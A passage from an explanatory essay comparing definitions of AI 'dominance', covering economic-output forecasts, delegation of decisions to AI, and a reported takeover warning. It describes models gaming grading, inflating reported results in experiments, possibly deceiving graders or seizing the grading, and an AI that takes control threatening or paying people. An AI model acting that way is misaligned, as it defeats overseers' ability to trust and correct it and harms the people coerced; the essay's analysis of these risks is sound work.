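| can take power against people's wishes | AI research, hacking, long-term planning, persuasion, avoiding detection | Most ordinary jobs |

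If dominance means economic output, many gaps matter at once, and forecasts based on what AI can do today come out low. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the reasoning:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
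3. AI would save 30% of the labour cost on those tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving is 15%.
4. A task that costs 15% less is about 17.6% more productive, because 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.176.

0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a slightly better version of the language models of the time. He objects to the 4.6% share of tasks, because he expects AI to learn many tasks that it could not do at all in 2024. If that share were ten times as large and nothing else changed, the gain would be about 8%. Even that is far from dominance, which would also require much larger savings per task. Someone who defines dominance by economic output can therefore accept that AI is progressing rapidly in mathematics and still expect dominance to take a long time.

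AI can gain control over decisions without robots. Narayanan mentions the fear that politicians, executives and generals will soon have to hand important decisions to AI because it reasons better than they do, and doubts the premise. But people also delegate to save time or because a rival is already doing it. If a minister has ten minutes to read an AI's 200-page analysis before signing a decision, the AI has made most of that decision.

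Companies' own figures give very different impressions of how much AI research still depends on people. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research, while at Google DeepMind people contributed to 88% of code changes. The figures measure different things, and a person can contribute to a code change without choosing its purpose.

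Paul Christiano's warning concerns the third meaning. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

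This argument depends on what AI systems try to do as well as what they can do. Even if it couldn't fold laundry, a model that has learned to seek high scores could get them by deceiving its human graders or, if capable enough, by taking control of the grading.

The research experiments provide mixed evidence about cheating. Owen and Bye caught both of their models inflating their results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, which they attribute partly to careful instructions and task design, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' work. Developers can evidently reduce cheating in some settings, but reviewers can only count what they notice, and Christiano worries about models that become better at hiding it. Repeating a training run is also very different from seizing power, and none of these experiments tests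 whether a model would go that far.

The access people give machines also matters. In Grace's reading group, one participant suggested building the first human-level machines without any network connection and with power cells that people would have to replace. Others replied that less careful competitors would gain an advantage. Twelve years later, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a computer, an email account, a budget and the open web, because that kind of research requires them.

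An AI that took control would still depend on people to keep power stations and chip factories running until robots could run them. It could pay those people, threaten them or leave them in their jobs. The gap in dexterity would limit what the AI could do without people, but would not necessarily stop it from giving them orders.

Christiano's three years end in November 2029. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work in 2050, if it ever does. A person could accept both forecasts, since a takeover would require fewer abilities and so might come first, and a "high risk" of one does not mean it is probable. But an AI that could outmanoeuvre governments could presumably also do a great deal of professional work, so the different definitions probably don't explain all 21 years between the dates.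 Much of the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, especially how much it will speed up its own development.
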